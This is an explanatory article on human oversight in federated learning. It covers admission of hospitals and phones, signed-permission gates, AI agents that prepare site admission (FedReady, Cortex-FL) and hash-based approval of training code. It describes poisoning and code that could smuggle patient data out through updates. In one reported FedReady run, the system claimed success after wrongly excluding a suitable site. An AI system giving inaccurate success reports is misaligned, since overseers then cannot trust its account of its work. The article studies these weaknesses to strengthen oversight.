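# Human oversight mechanisms in federated learning systems

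## What is federated learning, and which of its decisions call for human judgement?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data held by many organisations or devices, without gathering the data in one place. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends back only the changed model. McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced and named the method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016). They had phones in mind, because the messages people type and the photos they take are good training data, but people have reasons not to share them. Hospitals, banks and national laboratories have since adopted the method for records that law or policy stops them from pooling.

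A federation consists of the participants and the rules they have agreed. A site is an organisation, such as a hospital, that holds data and trains the model on it locally. The coordinator is the party whose server sends out the model and combines what the sites send back. Software does nearly all of this work, but people still have to decide whether the project should exist, who may join, what code may run next to patient records, and whether anyone should use the result. These decisions make up the human oversight of a federation, and the person deciding can see much more in some cases than in others.

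### One training round

Training proceeds in rounds. The coordinator picks the participants and sends each of them the current model and a training program. Each participant runs the program on its own records and returns an update, which is either the new model parameters (the numbers inside the model) or the change in them. The coordinator then combines the updates into one new model, a step called aggregation, and the next round starts from that model. In the standard description, from *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019), the rounds continue until an engineer monitoring the training decides to stop it.

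Aggregation is usually a weighted average. If participant k has n_k records and returns the parameters w_k, and N is the number of records across everyone in the round, the new model is

w = Σ (n_k / N) · w_k

The coordinator does this for every parameter in the model. Take just one parameter, and three hospitals with 100, 300 and 600 records whose local training ends at 0.2, 0.4 and 0.5. N is 1,000, the weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, and

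w = 0.1 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.02 + 0.12 + 0.30 = 0.44

A plain average would give about 0.37. The weighted result is closer to the largest hospital's value because that hospital has most of the records. This weighting is reasonable, but somebody still had to choose it before training began. The hospitals must also begin each round from the same model. When McMahan and colleagues averaged two digit-recognition models trained from different random starting points, the averaged model performed badly, but when the two models shared a starting point, the averaged model did better on the full training set than either of them.

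### Hospitals and phones

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. A cross-silo federation typically has 2 to 100 participants, which are organisations or the data centres of one organisation. Each is identifiable, almost always available, and able to take part in every round. A cross-device federation may draw on as many as ten billion phones or other devices. The coordinator uses no client identifiers, a given device will probably take part only once, and 5% or more of the devices in a round drop out. Training one model across devices typically involves 100,000 to 10 million of them, 50 to 5,000 at a time, over 500 to 10,000 rounds and one to ten days.

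When the participants are hospitals, a person can read each application, call the data owner, ask about the legal basis, and remember that last month's updates looked odd. Nobody can consider phones one by one, because there are no applications to read, there are no names to attach a history to, and at 10,000 rounds in ten days a new batch of updates arrives about every 86 seconds. People can still decide which kinds of device are eligible, such as those that are plugged in, idle and on unmetered wi-fi, and a phone's owner can opt out.

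For comparison, *From Pilots to Production* (Kotevska, Carlson and colleagues, 2026), which gathers lessons from US national laboratories and other deployments, describes a cross-silo run. Four supercomputers at three laboratories adapted a language model to chemistry tasks in eight rounds. If every machine reported in every round, there would be 32 updates, few enough for a committee to discuss each one. But the committee might not be able to interpret an update to a model with seven billion parameters.

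### Poisoning and two privacy protections

Poisoning means harming the shared model through bad data or updates. In the example above, if the smallest hospital sent 20 instead of 0.2, the average would rise from 0.44 to 2.42. The usual technical defence is robust aggregation, which combines updates by a rule that limits the influence of outliers.

Keeping records at the site does not by itself make the updates anonymous, and AEPD (2025), the Spanish data protection authority, warns against assuming that it does. Someone who studies an update may be able to infer things about the records behind it. Secure aggregation is a cryptographic method that shows the coordinator the sum of the updates but no single one, because each participant masks its update before sending it. It does not stop poisoning, as GovTech's *Privacy and Security Controls* points out, and it takes away the very thing that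 a human reviewer of updates would want to look at. (GovTech is the Singapore government's technology agency.)

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much one person's data can change what a federation releases. Participants usually achieve it by capping each record's influence on training and adding random noise. More noise generally makes the model less accurate. People must choose how strict the limit should be, because the mathematics does not determine it. GovTech publishes no threshold, and asks each federation to justify its choice and record who accepted the remaining risk.

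### One model from proposal to retirement

Suppose the three hospitals want a model that predicts sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. GovTech's *Federated Learning Deployment Guide* (July 2026) offers advice on cross-silo federations of this kind. GovTech tested the underlying software in the government's own cloud, but that is not evidence of how well the people in the process judge what they see.

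The first decision is whether to do the project. The sponsor, who funds it, sees a proposal that describes the problem, the expected benefit, the reason for using federated learning and the alternatives the team considered. Data protection and security staff look at what will leave each hospital.

The next step is admitting the hospital, which requires its data owner to approve local use of the data and the federation to accept the hospital under its rules. GovTech's *From Simulation to Cross-Silo Cloud Deployment* says the people admitting a site should confirm its legal identity, contacts and digital certificate, along with the schema, sensitivity, quality and expected size of its dataset. The federation therefore decides mostly from documentation about the data, without seeing any patient records.

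Each hospital must then accept code that somebody else wrote and run it alongside its patient records. Its security staff may read the code, but more often they review scan results and digital signatures and decide whose signature to trust.

Once training starts, each round's updates have to be accepted, and in practice the aggregation rule does this rather than a person. Operators monitor which sites took part, how many dropped out, how accuracy is changing and, where secure aggregation permits it, statistics on individual updates.

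When training ends, the federation decides whether to release the finished model. The model owner, who set the criteria for release, sees accuracy figures for the whole federation and for each hospital. The owner should also see the results of privacy tests such as membership inference, which checks whether an outsider could infer from the model's behaviour that a given patient's record was in the training data. GovTech's *Training, Evaluation, and Model Management* adds a record of the code version, privacy settings and participating sites, so that a reviewer can see what went into the model.

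After a model is released, each hospital's clinical and technical leaders have to decide whether to use it. The relevant figure is the model's performance at their own hospital, because a sepsis model that does well on average may do well mainly at the hospital that supplied 600 of the 1,000 records.

The last decision is whether to withdraw the model. On-call staff see an alarm, a drop in accuracy or an incident report and pass it to the model owner, who can restore the previous approved version or retire the model.

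GovTech's *Governance, Approval, and Cost Considerations* names the decisions that require a formal signature:

- approving the use case
- admitting a participant
- choosing the privacy controls
- releasing the model
- putting it into production
- accepting whatever risk remains

The table compares that list with the seven decisions in the sepsis project. The entries on undoing a decision are based partly on the rollback and certificate procedures in GovTech's *Appendices* and partly on reasoning about how training works.

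| Decision | How often it recurs | Can anyone undo it? | On GovTech's sign-off list? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use case | Once per project, and again if the purpose changes | Yes, by stopping the project | Yes |
| Admission | Once per site, and again when participants change | Only for the future: revoking a certificate keeps a site out of later rounds | Yes |
| Code | Every new version | Only for the future: the site can replace the code but cannot recall what it already sent out | No |
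| Update acceptance | Every round, for every site | Only by returning to an earlier saved model and training again | No |
| Release | Every model version | Partly: the federation can block further export, but copies may remain outside | Yes |
| Local use | Every version, at each site | Yes, though not for patients whose care it has already affected | Yes, as production deployment |
| Withdrawal | Rarely | Yes, by approving the model again | No |

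GovTech handles the three decisions without a signature in other ways. It uses signed and scanned software packages for code, monitoring for updates, and incident procedures for withdrawal. Still, the guide requires no signature for accepting updates, although this is the most frequent decision in the table and among the hardest to reverse. Once the coordinator has computed 0.44, the 0.2 is no longer visible in it, and every later round builds on the result.

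### Three ways for a person to be involved

People can control a process like this in different ways, and the usual terms for them ("human in the loop", "human on the loop") are vague. Baum and Laux (2026) propose a clearer way to distinguish them in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, by asking what happens if the person does nothing.

Under review of each case, the process waits until someone approves, and Baum and Laux compare that person to a gate. Admission and release work this way in the sepsis project. A compulsory signature still counts as a gate when signing has become routine, so the term refers only to the person's place in the process, not to how carefully they check.

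Under monitoring with power to intervene, the process continues unless someone stops it, as with the engineer who watches the rounds and may halt them. A gate instead requires a human to approve an action before the system takes it. The two can look similar when a monitored system gives the reviewer a minute to object before it acts. If the reviewer is away, however, the monitored system acts once the minute is up, while the gated system does not act.

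The third form is approving rules in advance. People set limits, and software applies them to cases that nobody looks at. Baum and Laux add that someone must be able to inspect the results and revise the rules, since otherwise the rules are simply part of the design. They wrote about systems in operation, not about training, but their test carries over easily because a training round also follows a default course when nobody steps in.

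One control can combine all three. GovTech recommends an alarm for the privacy budget, which is the total privacy loss allowed in a federation under differential privacy. People set the budget in advance, and the monitoring system tracks it over the training rounds. When the budget runs out, training halts and the matter goes to the model owner and the data protection officer, who act as a gate if training can resume only with their approval.

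Cross-device federations rely mostly on the third form. *Toward provably private learning from federated data* (Daly, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) describes the clearest current example, Google's new system for its Android keyboard. Unlike in a textbook round, the phones no longer train anything. They upload encrypted training data, and each upload carries a policy that specifies which programs may ever process it. The programs run on Google's servers inside trusted execution environments, hardware that keeps even the server's operator from reading the data inside. Before uploading, a phone checks that the policy appears in a public log, where outsiders can also read the programs. Google still counts this as federated learning because its researchers redefined the term in 2024 around participants' control over their data and over the programs that may use it. No person approves any phone or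 any upload. People exercise judgement when they write the programs and the policy, and outsiders who read the log may contribute theirs. Daly and colleagues also acknowledge that the current hardware has known security limitations.

Each form has a typical way of failing. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes approval of every decision as the strongest and slowest control, which decays into rubber-stamping (nominal oversight) as volume grows. Monitoring depends on people staying alert, and their alertness fades. People who only set objectives and review totals find out late about harm to individuals. These findings and arguments concern automation in general, so applying them to federations is an inference. It seems fair at least for rubber-stamping, because federations grow. Kotevska and colleagues associate manual approvals with pilots that have few sites, and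 recommend that production systems rely on reusable admission procedures and approvals based on standard evidence.

### Overseeing the training and overseeing the model in use

Most writing on human oversight is about people who watch a finished system and correct its outputs. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, define oversight as deliberate human activity to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task, in which people monitor its operation and output and intervene when necessary. In one of their examples, software flags possible bleeding in a head scan and a senior radiologist audits the diagnoses. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS, 2025) likewise treats human oversight as oversight of automated decision-making. Baum and Laux also consider only systems in operation.

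The radiologist has a scan, a patient and a flag that is either right or wrong. A person overseeing federated training has only documents, signatures, averages and test scores, and may not learn for months that a decision was a mistake. Studies of how well people catch a model's errors are therefore at best indirect evidence of how well they would catch a bad update or a risky release. Retraining connects the two kinds of oversight. Gaube and colleagues include a slower layer in which developers watch for declining performance and retrain the system, which for a federated model means restarting the training rounds.

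Little research directly examines human involvement in federated training. Rodríguez-Barroso, García-Márquez and colleagues (2025) found in their review, *Challenges of Trustworthy Federated Learning*, that it was still a novel topic without an established method. Human involvement is hard to scale across so many devices, and attackers can also manipulate the feedback people give. Most of the work they found involves people at the participant's end, where they influence the local model and have made some local models more robust and less biased. Involving people at the coordinator's end usually requires extra assumptions. In one proposal, the coordinator's side generates synthetic data for people to check and label because it has no real records to show them.

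## Who decides which organisations and devices may take part?

People have more control over admission to a cross-silo federation than over almost anything that happens later. There are few applicants, each can be identified and contacted, and refusing one leaves nothing to undo. When a hospital applies, for example, its ethics committee, data owner and security team must each agree to take part, and the existing members must agree to admit it. In cross-device federations, software admits the phones and people only set the conditions.

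### How a hospital joins

Taking part in a federated study can require many permissions, as in the atomCAT2 study of anal cancer. The disease is rare, so no single hospital has many patients. In *An international multi-centre study to develop and validate federated learning-based prognostic models*, Theophanous, Lønne and colleagues (2026) trained models on 1,428 patients at 14 centres and tested them on 277 patients at two more. Each of the 16 centres, in Europe and Australia, needed approval from an ethics committee or equivalent body to use its patients' data. Each then gave the study coordinator a copy of its data-access approval, with the name of the approving body and a reference number. For the UK centres, the Health Research Authority approved the study centrally.

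The coordinator collected these permissions but did not decide whether a hospital's use of its own records was proper. *Advancing Privacy-Preserving Health Care Analytics and Implementation of the Personal Health Train* describes the same arrangement, in which each institution's ethics board approved the work and the lead partner kept copies. Theophanous and colleagues say that federated learning let them avoid complicated data-protection issues and data-sharing agreements, which is plausible, but the centres still had to go through local reviews. Their account covers only centres that obtained permission, so it does not show how often committees refuse or how well they judge.

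Ethics committees mainly consider whether a use of records is acceptable, and somebody else has to check the records' quality. In atomCAT2 the centres did this themselves, and the coordinator never saw an individual patient's record. The centres agreed on a dictionary that defined every data item, dropped HIV and HPV status because they recorded them inconsistently, and spot-checked the records they had extracted.

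A joining hospital also signs a federation agreement, which is the contract between the members. Ellrott, Malladi and colleagues (2026), in *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning*, recommend that it specify:

- who is legally responsible for the data
- who may see the code and the models
- how quickly a committee must answer requests for access
- what happens when a patient withdraws consent or a site leaves
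- how members report and respond to a breach or a poisoned model

Members should also agree in advance how other sites can join. Some federations spread these terms over several documents. STRONG-AYA, a European network for people who develop cancer between the ages of 15 and 39, has a consortium agreement, agreements on data access and a service contract with the company that hosts its servers. Stark, Lindner and colleagues (2026) report in *A Blueprint for National and International Healthcare Data Ecosystems* that this company has no say in the research questions and no right to the data. *Federating European REgistries for Stroke* describes a similar arrangement, in which each registry or hospital stays responsible for its own data and the platform's operators only provide the infrastructure.

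The hospital's security team also has reasons to hesitate, because a site in a federation accepts requests from outside and runs other people's code on its computers, which often means making exceptions to the hospital's security rules. How a site approves that code is a separate decision. The team has to decide which network connections to open and what to log. It also has to consider cost, because a partner who schedules too many jobs can run up a large cloud bill for the host. Ellrott and colleagues, who build such networks, advise starting these conversations early because they can take the longest, though they did not measure how long the reviews take.

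Once everyone has agreed, an administrator issues the hospital's credentials, typically a digital certificate that lets the coordinator's server recognise the hospital's machine. A federation of eight German university hospitals used encrypted connections, a username and password, and a list of approved internet addresses, according to *Real world federated learning with a knowledge distilled transformer for cardiac CT*. These controls ensure that any machine trying to connect belongs to a hospital that people have already approved, so nobody has to make that judgement while the system is running.

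A federation also needs rules for suspension and exit in advance, because it has little time to debate who may disconnect a site when it suspects a break-in there. Disconnecting the site does not remove its earlier contributions, and removing them is much harder. Ellrott and colleagues also want members to agree beforehand which rights and obligations survive a site's departure, such as its claim on a model it helped train.

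### Open Health: an agreement that software can enforce

In most federations, the information that determines whether a hospital may take a particular action is scattered across contracts, certificates and software settings, so it is hard to say afterwards why somebody got access. *Admission Mechanisms for Scalable Federated Health Data Collaboration* (Fenoglio, Nieroda and colleagues, October 2026) presents Open Health, a proof of concept from University College London that puts this information in one place.

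1. The organisations approve a context for the project, which fixes its purpose, its members and the rules that apply. Each administrator proves their organisation's identity with a certificate, and the context takes effect only when a quorum (an agreed number of organisations) has approved it.
2. An authorised issuer gives each participant a narrow signed permission. It names the operation, the resource, the purpose and the scope, and it is valid only in that context.
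3. When a participant wants to do something, it sends the permission along with a fresh signature made with its own private key. A thief who copied the permission but not the key could not use it.
4. A gate compares the request with the permission and the rules and returns ALLOW or DENY before the request reaches the training software.
5. The gate signs a record of who asked, what they asked for, which rules applied, what the answer was and why. Anyone with the federation's public key can later confirm that nobody has altered the record.

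People make decisions in the first two steps, and software does the rest. The quorum affects whether a single hospital can block the project. *Federated Computing as Code (FCaC)* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026), which sets out the underlying design, tested a quorum of two out of two, so either hospital could. With a quorum of three out of five, two hospitals could be bound by terms they had voted against, unless their agreement let them leave.

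In the main test, hospitals A and B were established members, and hospital C joined under a sponsor with permission only to submit training updates. It could not use the model it helped to train. Ordinary onboarding tends to give every new member the same role, so this option is useful for a federation that wants an organisation's data without offering full membership. People would still have to negotiate whether hospital C has a good reason to accept these terms.

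| Request | Answer |
|---|---|
| A member asks for an operation that its permission covers | ALLOW |
| Hospital C submits an update | ALLOW |
| Hospital C asks to use the model | DENY |
| A participant asks for tissue types outside its permission | DENY |
| A participant presents a permission tied to somebody else's key | DENY |
| A participant presents a permission from a different context | DENY |

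Every answer the gate gave matched what the designers expected. It took a median of 1.21 milliseconds to allow a request and 1.20 milliseconds to refuse one that went beyond its permission. These figures come from 1,000 requests of each kind, sent one at a time, so they do not show how the gate would perform under heavy traffic. The study also did not cover the slow part of the process, in which real organisations negotiate an agreement.

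Admitting hospital C also improved the model, which classified images of bowel tissue. Recall, the share of images of a given type that the model correctly identifies, rose on average from 50.2% to 67.4% for the two cancer-related tissue types, but only from 85.5% to 86.3% for the others. The researchers had made this outcome likely by dividing one public set of images among three simulated hospitals, with 90% of the cancer-related images going to hospital C and 5% each to A and B. The experiment shows that hospital C's updates reached the model and affected it, but real hospitals would differ in many other ways, and a real newcomer might improve the model much less.

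The researchers examined whether a participant could do more than its permission allowed. Their threat model excluded harm done within that permission, such as poisoning.

### Should anyone be able to override the gate?

Open Health's gate refuses any request with a missing, expired or unreadable permission, and no operator can override the refusal. The designers chose this deliberately, and there is a good case for it.

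The first benefit is consistency. Fenoglio and Treleaven describe how federations tend to drift as partners and software change. Each organisation interprets the rules in its own way, pairs of members agree on exceptions, and access comes to depend on which operator handles the request. With a fixed gate, the same request with the same permission gets the same answer at every site. Audits are also simpler, because a regulator who asks why hospital C was admitted can check a signed record instead of reconstructing the decision from old settings and logs. If an operator could override the gate, the real reason for some decisions might be known only to that operator, and an attacker could try to trick the operator into granting access. Because the gate fails closed, it denies access when there is a technical fault.

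The gate enforces a rule even when the rule is wrong. If an administrator entered the wrong purpose in hospital C's permission, the gate would reject all of hospital C's updates. If training went ahead anyway, it would do so without 90% of the cancer-related images. In the experiment, recall was 67.4% with those images and 50.2% without them. An operator who noticed the mistake could not override the gate to accept the updates.

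A rule can also be too generous. In the earlier prototype that Fenoglio and Treleaven describe, permissions were not tied to one project, so a participant could use a permission in any project that was active at the time. The gate applied the rule as written. The designers listed the problem among the prototype's limitations, and the October version rejects a permission from another context. Baum and Laux say that oversight by advance rules depends on this kind of revision. It required people to examine the rule itself, because a log of correctly signed ALLOW decisions would not have revealed the problem to anyone who assumed the rule was right.

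People still have some remedies without an override. If the gate wrongly refuses a request, an issuer can correct the permission and the participant can try again. If the gate wrongly allows one, the hospital that receives it can still refuse, because its own checks come after the gate. Cancelling a valid permission early is harder. The prototype in *Federated Computing as Code* could not do this immediately, and Fenoglio and colleagues list revocation among the matters that need further evaluation. *Auditable Session Admission for Cross-Silo Federated Learning* (Fenoglio and Treleaven, 2026) suggests ending the session, changing the signing keys or using permissions that expire quickly. The first two can also shut out participants who have done nothing wrong.

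The argument against an override seems stronger for training than for using the model. If the gate wrongly blocks a hospital's update, the hospital misses a round or two while somebody fixes the permission, but a doctor whose request for a prediction is wrongly blocked may have a patient who cannot wait. Many hospital record systems let clinicians break the access rules in an emergency and review each case afterwards. Open Health uses one gate for both training and use, so a federation that adopted it for patient care would have to decide whether to allow a similar exception.

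Either way, most of the human judgement moves to the people who write the rules. They decide what counts as an acceptable purpose, how narrow a permission should be, when it expires and how many organisations must approve. Some questions cannot be written as such rules. For example, Fenoglio and Treleaven leave each hospital to determine whether its patients' consent covers the study. The Open Health tests show that the gate follows its rules, but nobody has yet tested whether hospitals write good rules, or whether anyone reads the signed records once the system is running.

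### FedReady: AI agents propose and software admits

Open Health establishes whether a hospital has permission to take part, but not whether it has suitable data. That question arises again with every new task, even among organisations that have worked together for years. For example, a hospital's thousands of retinal photographs may suit one eye study but not another.

*FedReady* (Xu, Roth and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that NVIDIA researchers released in November 2026. Its AI agents can make proposals, but only the runtime, the ordinary software that runs the federation, can admit a site.

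Suppose the task is to recognise glaucoma, an eye disease, in retinal photographs. The server requests a summary of the data at every site. The summary leaves out the patient records and the codebook, which explains what the codes in the records mean. The server keeps every site that might qualify. An agent at each of those sites then writes a program to convert the local data into a shared format. Software at the site tests the program on up to eight real records and checks, among other things, that the labels refer to glaucoma and existed before the agent started work. If the program passes, it converts the rest of the data and the software checks the result. The runtime admits the site only if that exact version of the program has passed. The agents then stop, and normal training begins.

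The first stage is deliberately lenient because no later check can restore a suitable site that the server drops. If the server keeps an unsuitable site, the site's own check can still remove it.

The researchers tested the system on 39 simulated sites and four tasks, giving 156 site-task pairs, of which 32 were suitable. The first stage kept 49 pairs, including all 32 suitable ones, so its recall was 1.00. Its precision, the share of kept pairs that were suitable, was 0.65. The local checks then removed the 17 unsuitable pairs without losing any suitable ones.

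| Task | Kept by the first stage | Removed by local checks | Admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outline the optic disc | 12 | 4 | 8 |
| Outline the optic cup | 8 | 2 | 6 |
| Recognise glaucoma | 19 | 9 | 10 |
| Locate the optic disc | 10 | 2 | 8 |
| Total | 49 | 17 | 32 |

Glaucoma had the most false positives because its labels often can't be interpreted without the codebook, which the server has no access to. One site's diagnosis columns were full of numbers with no codebook to explain them, so the local check rejected the site. A human reviewer at the coordinator would also have lacked the codebook, which is a good reason to make this decision at the site.

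The result is impressive, but it comes from public datasets on a single computer, and the researchers set the correct answers themselves. It is also unclear how much the runtime's checks on meaning contributed. When Xu and colleagues switched off the checks on what the labels meant in one glaucoma run, the system still admitted no unsuitable site, though it lost one suitable site. In that run, the agents may have been cautious enough to keep out unsuitable sites without those checks. The choice of agent also matters, since in separate tests two other agent set-ups each missed five of the 32 suitable cases, although neither admitted an unsuitable site.

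Xu and colleagues also examined 19 failures from the system's development. They attributed 15 to one component making a decision that belonged to another, or to information that was lost or changed on the way. In one case, the software treated "seg" in a folder name as a sign that the folder held segmentations (outlines drawn on images), so it left the folder's diagnostic labels out of the site's summary. The agent reasonably concluded that the site had nothing to offer, and the run reported success even though it had left out a suitable site with 4,217 images. The researchers classified the failures themselves, without a second assessor. They do not know the total number of attempts, so 15 out of 19 is not a failure rate.

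In this case, a human reviewer who saw only the final list of sites would have found nothing wrong with it. The reviewer would also need the list of rejected sites and the reasons, and even then "not applicable" might have looked convincing. FedReady records a reason for every exclusion, but the simulation skipped the human approval that the researchers say a real deployment would need, so it offers no evidence about what a reviewer would catch. They also point out that simplifying preparation makes it easier to assemble a federation from the wrong sites.

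In *Cortex-FL* (Sun, Peng and colleagues, 2026), another system from the same month, AI agents find partners and negotiate terms, but the owner who organises the training must approve a fixed list of participants before the software issues them signed credentials. Owners can also approve a limited policy in advance for repeated steps, and no policy can extend itself. Payments always need a click. The demonstration, which used four computers and a standard set of photographs of animals and vehicles, showed that the approval step works as software. It did not test whether owners would notice if their agent recommended an unsuitable partner.

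### Admission when the participants are phones

In a cross-device federation, the server admits or rejects a phone within moments, using two kinds of check that people set up beforehand.

The first is device attestation. The phone's built-in security features produce a signed statement that, for instance, the phone is genuine, its system software is unmodified and the request comes from the official app. The server verifies the signature and rejects the phone if the statement is missing or wrong. In *Towards Federated Learning at Scale* (2019), Bonawitz and colleagues at Google explain that they wanted phones to take part anonymously, so they could not ask users to log in. They used attestation to keep out fake devices instead.

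The second check is eligibility. Besides being idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi, the phone may have to meet a project's own conditions, such as a language, an app version or a minimum amount of data. The server then picks some of the phones that qualify.

Eligibility rules affect who shapes the model. A rule that requires recent hardware and home wi-fi will exclude many poorer users, and the model may serve them less well. To detect this, someone has to compare the people who take part with the people who use the product, which is difficult when participants are anonymous. Reviewing individual rejections would not reveal the problem, because every rejected phone did fail the test.

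Large federations of phones get some protection from their size that small federations of hospitals lack. Suppose a million phones are eligible, the server picks 1,000 at random for each round, and an attacker owns 100 genuine phones. On average, one of the attacker's phones will be picked every ten rounds. In a federation of three hospitals, a single bad participant is in every round and may supply a large part of the data, which is one reason careful admission matters more among hospitals. The protection for phones weakens if the attacker can control many more of them, and attestation is useful mainly because it makes it harder to create large numbers of fake phones.

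### Why a proven identity is not enough

Certificates, signed permissions and device attestation establish who or what is taking part, but not whether the participant has good data or means well.

In the earlier poisoning example, the smallest of three hospitals distorted the shared model with a single bad update. That hospital could have had a valid certificate, ethics committee approval and permission for exactly this operation. A gate like Open Health's would then have returned ALLOW and signed a record of the decision. The federation could later use that record to trace the update to the hospital, but the gate would not have kept the update out of the model.

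The same gap exists with phones. Bonawitz and colleagues say that attestation gives some protection against poisoning through compromised devices, but acknowledge that they did not address people who use many unmodified phones to steer a model. A genuine phone can send misleading data because its owner types nonsense into it.

Honest participants can have bad data as well. Xu and colleagues also tried FedReady on ten sets of records from patients with bowel cancer. In one set, all 62 patient identifiers matched across two sources, but in 32 of the matched records the patient's sex differed between the sources. FedReady held the set back. It can catch mistakes like this because it examines the data at the site, but the checks run on the site's own computers, so a site that wanted to deceive the federation could tamper with them. Xu and colleagues say that they do not defend against this.

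Some designers therefore treat admission as provisional. *Governance-Aware Federated Learning for Multi-Agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes that the federation reassess its participants during training and accept each one, give it less weight or quarantine it. Each participant has a trust score between 0 and 1 based on its past conduct, and can regain lost trust by behaving well. The framework treats a site's report on its own model's fairness as unverified, because the site may be malicious. People would still have to decide what score leads to quarantine and who hears appeals from hospitals that dispute their scores. Screening the updates is harder still, since updates from a hospital with unusual patients can look much like those from one trying to do damage.

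## How does a site approve the code that will run on its data?

Admission checks protect a federation from its members. A hospital also needs protection from the code that the federation sends it.

Training code must read the records to learn from them, and it also determines what goes into the update. If one layer of a model has 1,000 parameters, a malicious program could replace the learned values with the blood pressures of 1,000 patients, and the update would still have the right size and format. Encrypting the connection would not help, because the stolen data would be sent through it like any other update.

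Researchers often have a lot of control over the code that runs on a site's data. In FLIP, a platform from the London AI Centre, users cannot control what happens on the server, but they can adjust how the program loads data and trains the model at the site, according to the platform's documentation, *Federated Learning Nodes*.

Code written in good faith can also send out more than a hospital expects. Hindawi, Szubstarski and colleagues (2025), in *Federated learning for lesion segmentation in multiple sclerosis*, trained and tested a model on 512 MRI cases at three sites. Besides model parameters, each site shared a summary of its images, including their sizes and brightness, which the software needed to configure itself. The researchers disclosed this, and the summary was probably harmless, but a hospital that had agreed to share only model parameters would have had to read the code or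 its documentation to learn that anything else was being sent.

### Fed-BioMed checks that approved code has not changed

Fed-BioMed is open-source software for federated learning across hospitals, developed mainly at Inria, the French national institute for computer science. The paper *Fed-BioMed* (Cremonesi, Vesin and colleagues, 2023) describes the software's procedure for approving a training plan, which is the Python code a researcher wants the hospitals to run. The plan defines the model and how to load the data, train the model and validate it.

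1. The researcher writes a plan and asks each hospital to approve it.
2. Somebody at the hospital inspects the code and approves or refuses it. In an undated planning page, Inria's *SP16-ITEM02*, the developers assigned this task to a clinician, who may not be able to read Python.
3. The hospital's software stores a hash of the approved code. A hash is a short value that a fixed formula computes from a file.
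4. Each time the researcher starts training, the software computes the hash again from the plan it has received. If the result does not match an approved plan, the code does not run.

The default formula, SHA-256, turns a file of any length into a 64-character hash. The hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba, and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. SHA-256's designers intended that nobody could feasibly construct a second file with the same hash as the first.

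Suppose a hospital approves a plan containing this line:

`update = train(model, images)`

The software stores the plan's hash, which begins, say, 7c41. The researcher later changes the line so that the program sends out the images themselves:

`update = images`

Suppose the new file's hash begins with e09b. Because it differs from the hash of the approved version, the hospital's software refuses to run the plan until somebody approves the new version. It would do the same if an honest researcher had changed the plan to fix a bug.

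A matching hash proves that the hospital approved the code about to run, but not that the code is safe. If the second line had been in the original plan and the reviewer had missed it, the hash would match in every round and the images would leave the hospital. The hash also cannot show whether the reviewer understood the plan or even opened it. Cremonesi and colleagues acknowledge that the procedure is not "a definitive fail-safe measure" against malicious users.

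Fed-BioMed was tested at three French cancer hospitals with approval switched on. Training took 40 rounds of just over a minute each. If the code was checked at each hospital in every round, three human approvals would have covered 120 automatic checks, so the reviewers did not slow down the training itself. The hospitals used public prostate scans, partly to make ethical approval easier, so a careless review would not have put their own patients at risk.

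### What the hash leaves out

As of May 2024, Fed-BioMed's installation instructions listed approval as off by default, so a hospital had to turn it on to get any protection from it. Even with approval on, the software accepted the example plans supplied with it unless the hospital disabled them separately. If somebody edited one of those example files, the software updated the stored hash at the next restart instead of blocking the file. Anyone who can edit files on the hospital's machine can already do a lot of damage, so the main risk here is that unreviewed code gets in by accident.

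*A Technical Policy Blueprint for Trustworthy Decentralized AI* (Kassem, Banks and colleagues, 2025), written by a team that includes Fed-BioMed developers, says that a site has to approve a workflow before it runs. The default may have changed by then, or the paper may describe a site with approval switched on, so a hospital should check its own settings.

The hash also does not cover a plan's arguments, the settings supplied when it runs. Hospitals must approve the plan's code, but the researcher can change the arguments without asking again. Cremonesi and colleagues allowed this because even minor changes could otherwise cause "insufferable delays" while several hospitals reviewed them. Their example is the dropout rate, the share of a network's units that training switches off at random. The reviewer sees that the plan uses dropout, and the researcher can then try different rates.

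Some arguments affect privacy more than others. In the French test, each hospital ran 25 training steps per round before sending its update. If the number of steps is an argument, a researcher could reduce it to one without changing the hash. An update from a single step generally reveals more about the underlying records than an update from many steps. Fed-BioMed lets hospitals override some training parameters, but someone at the hospital would have to know to restrict this one.

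### Central review and local approval

Hindawi and colleagues at the drug company Roche wanted to spare hospitals from reading code. They combined Kaapana, an open-source platform for medical images, with commercial software from Apheris that controls which programs may use a dataset. An engineer tests a model locally, converts it to run in the federation and uploads it to a central repository, where it is reviewed. The data custodian at each site, who is responsible for the dataset, then approves the model and specifies which data it may use. A data scientist can start training only after this approval.

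Each site must approve the federated configuration as well as the code, so settings get more scrutiny than in Fed-BioMed. However, the custodian may rely on the central reviewers' reading of the code. That seems sensible if the custodian is a radiologist, but it means the custodian's approval is not a second check on whether the code is safe.

In an undated Inria proposal, *training plan validation*, a developer suggested showing each plan's hash on the review page so that hospitals could share the work of reviewing code. One hospital could read the plan and email its hash to the others, which could then confirm that they had received the same code and decide whether to trust the reviewer. According to Kassem and colleagues, Flower, another framework, offers a version for sensitive settings that runs only applications that a trusted party has vetted and signed.

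*Multi-center End-to-End Medical Data Mining with FL-Net* (Süwer, Klemm et al., 2026) describes a system that separates the review of code from each site's review of the project. Researchers assemble a project from ready-made tools. Software scans each tool for malware and known vulnerabilities, and auditors can also examine it. Each site then receives a request showing which tools the project uses, which patient variables they will read and whether the finished model will be public. The site can refuse or accept, and if it accepts, it can exclude individual patients. A hospital manager can reasonably judge the request without reading code.

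The tools run in isolated containers with no internet access by default. This blocks most ways of leaking data, but the connection for updates has to stay open. A malware scan is unlikely to catch a program that copies records into a model's parameters, because all training code reads records and writes parameters.

### NVIDIA FLARE asks who sent the job

FLARE, NVIDIA's framework for federated learning, first checks who submitted the job. According to NVIDIA's *Identity Security*, each organisation keeps a policy file that specifies who may submit jobs to its machines and who may include custom code. In the sample policy, lead researchers from any organisation may submit jobs, but only those from the site's own organisation may include custom code. A lead researcher at hospital A could therefore run a new program on hospital A's records, but could use only the components already available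 at hospital B to work on hospital B's records.

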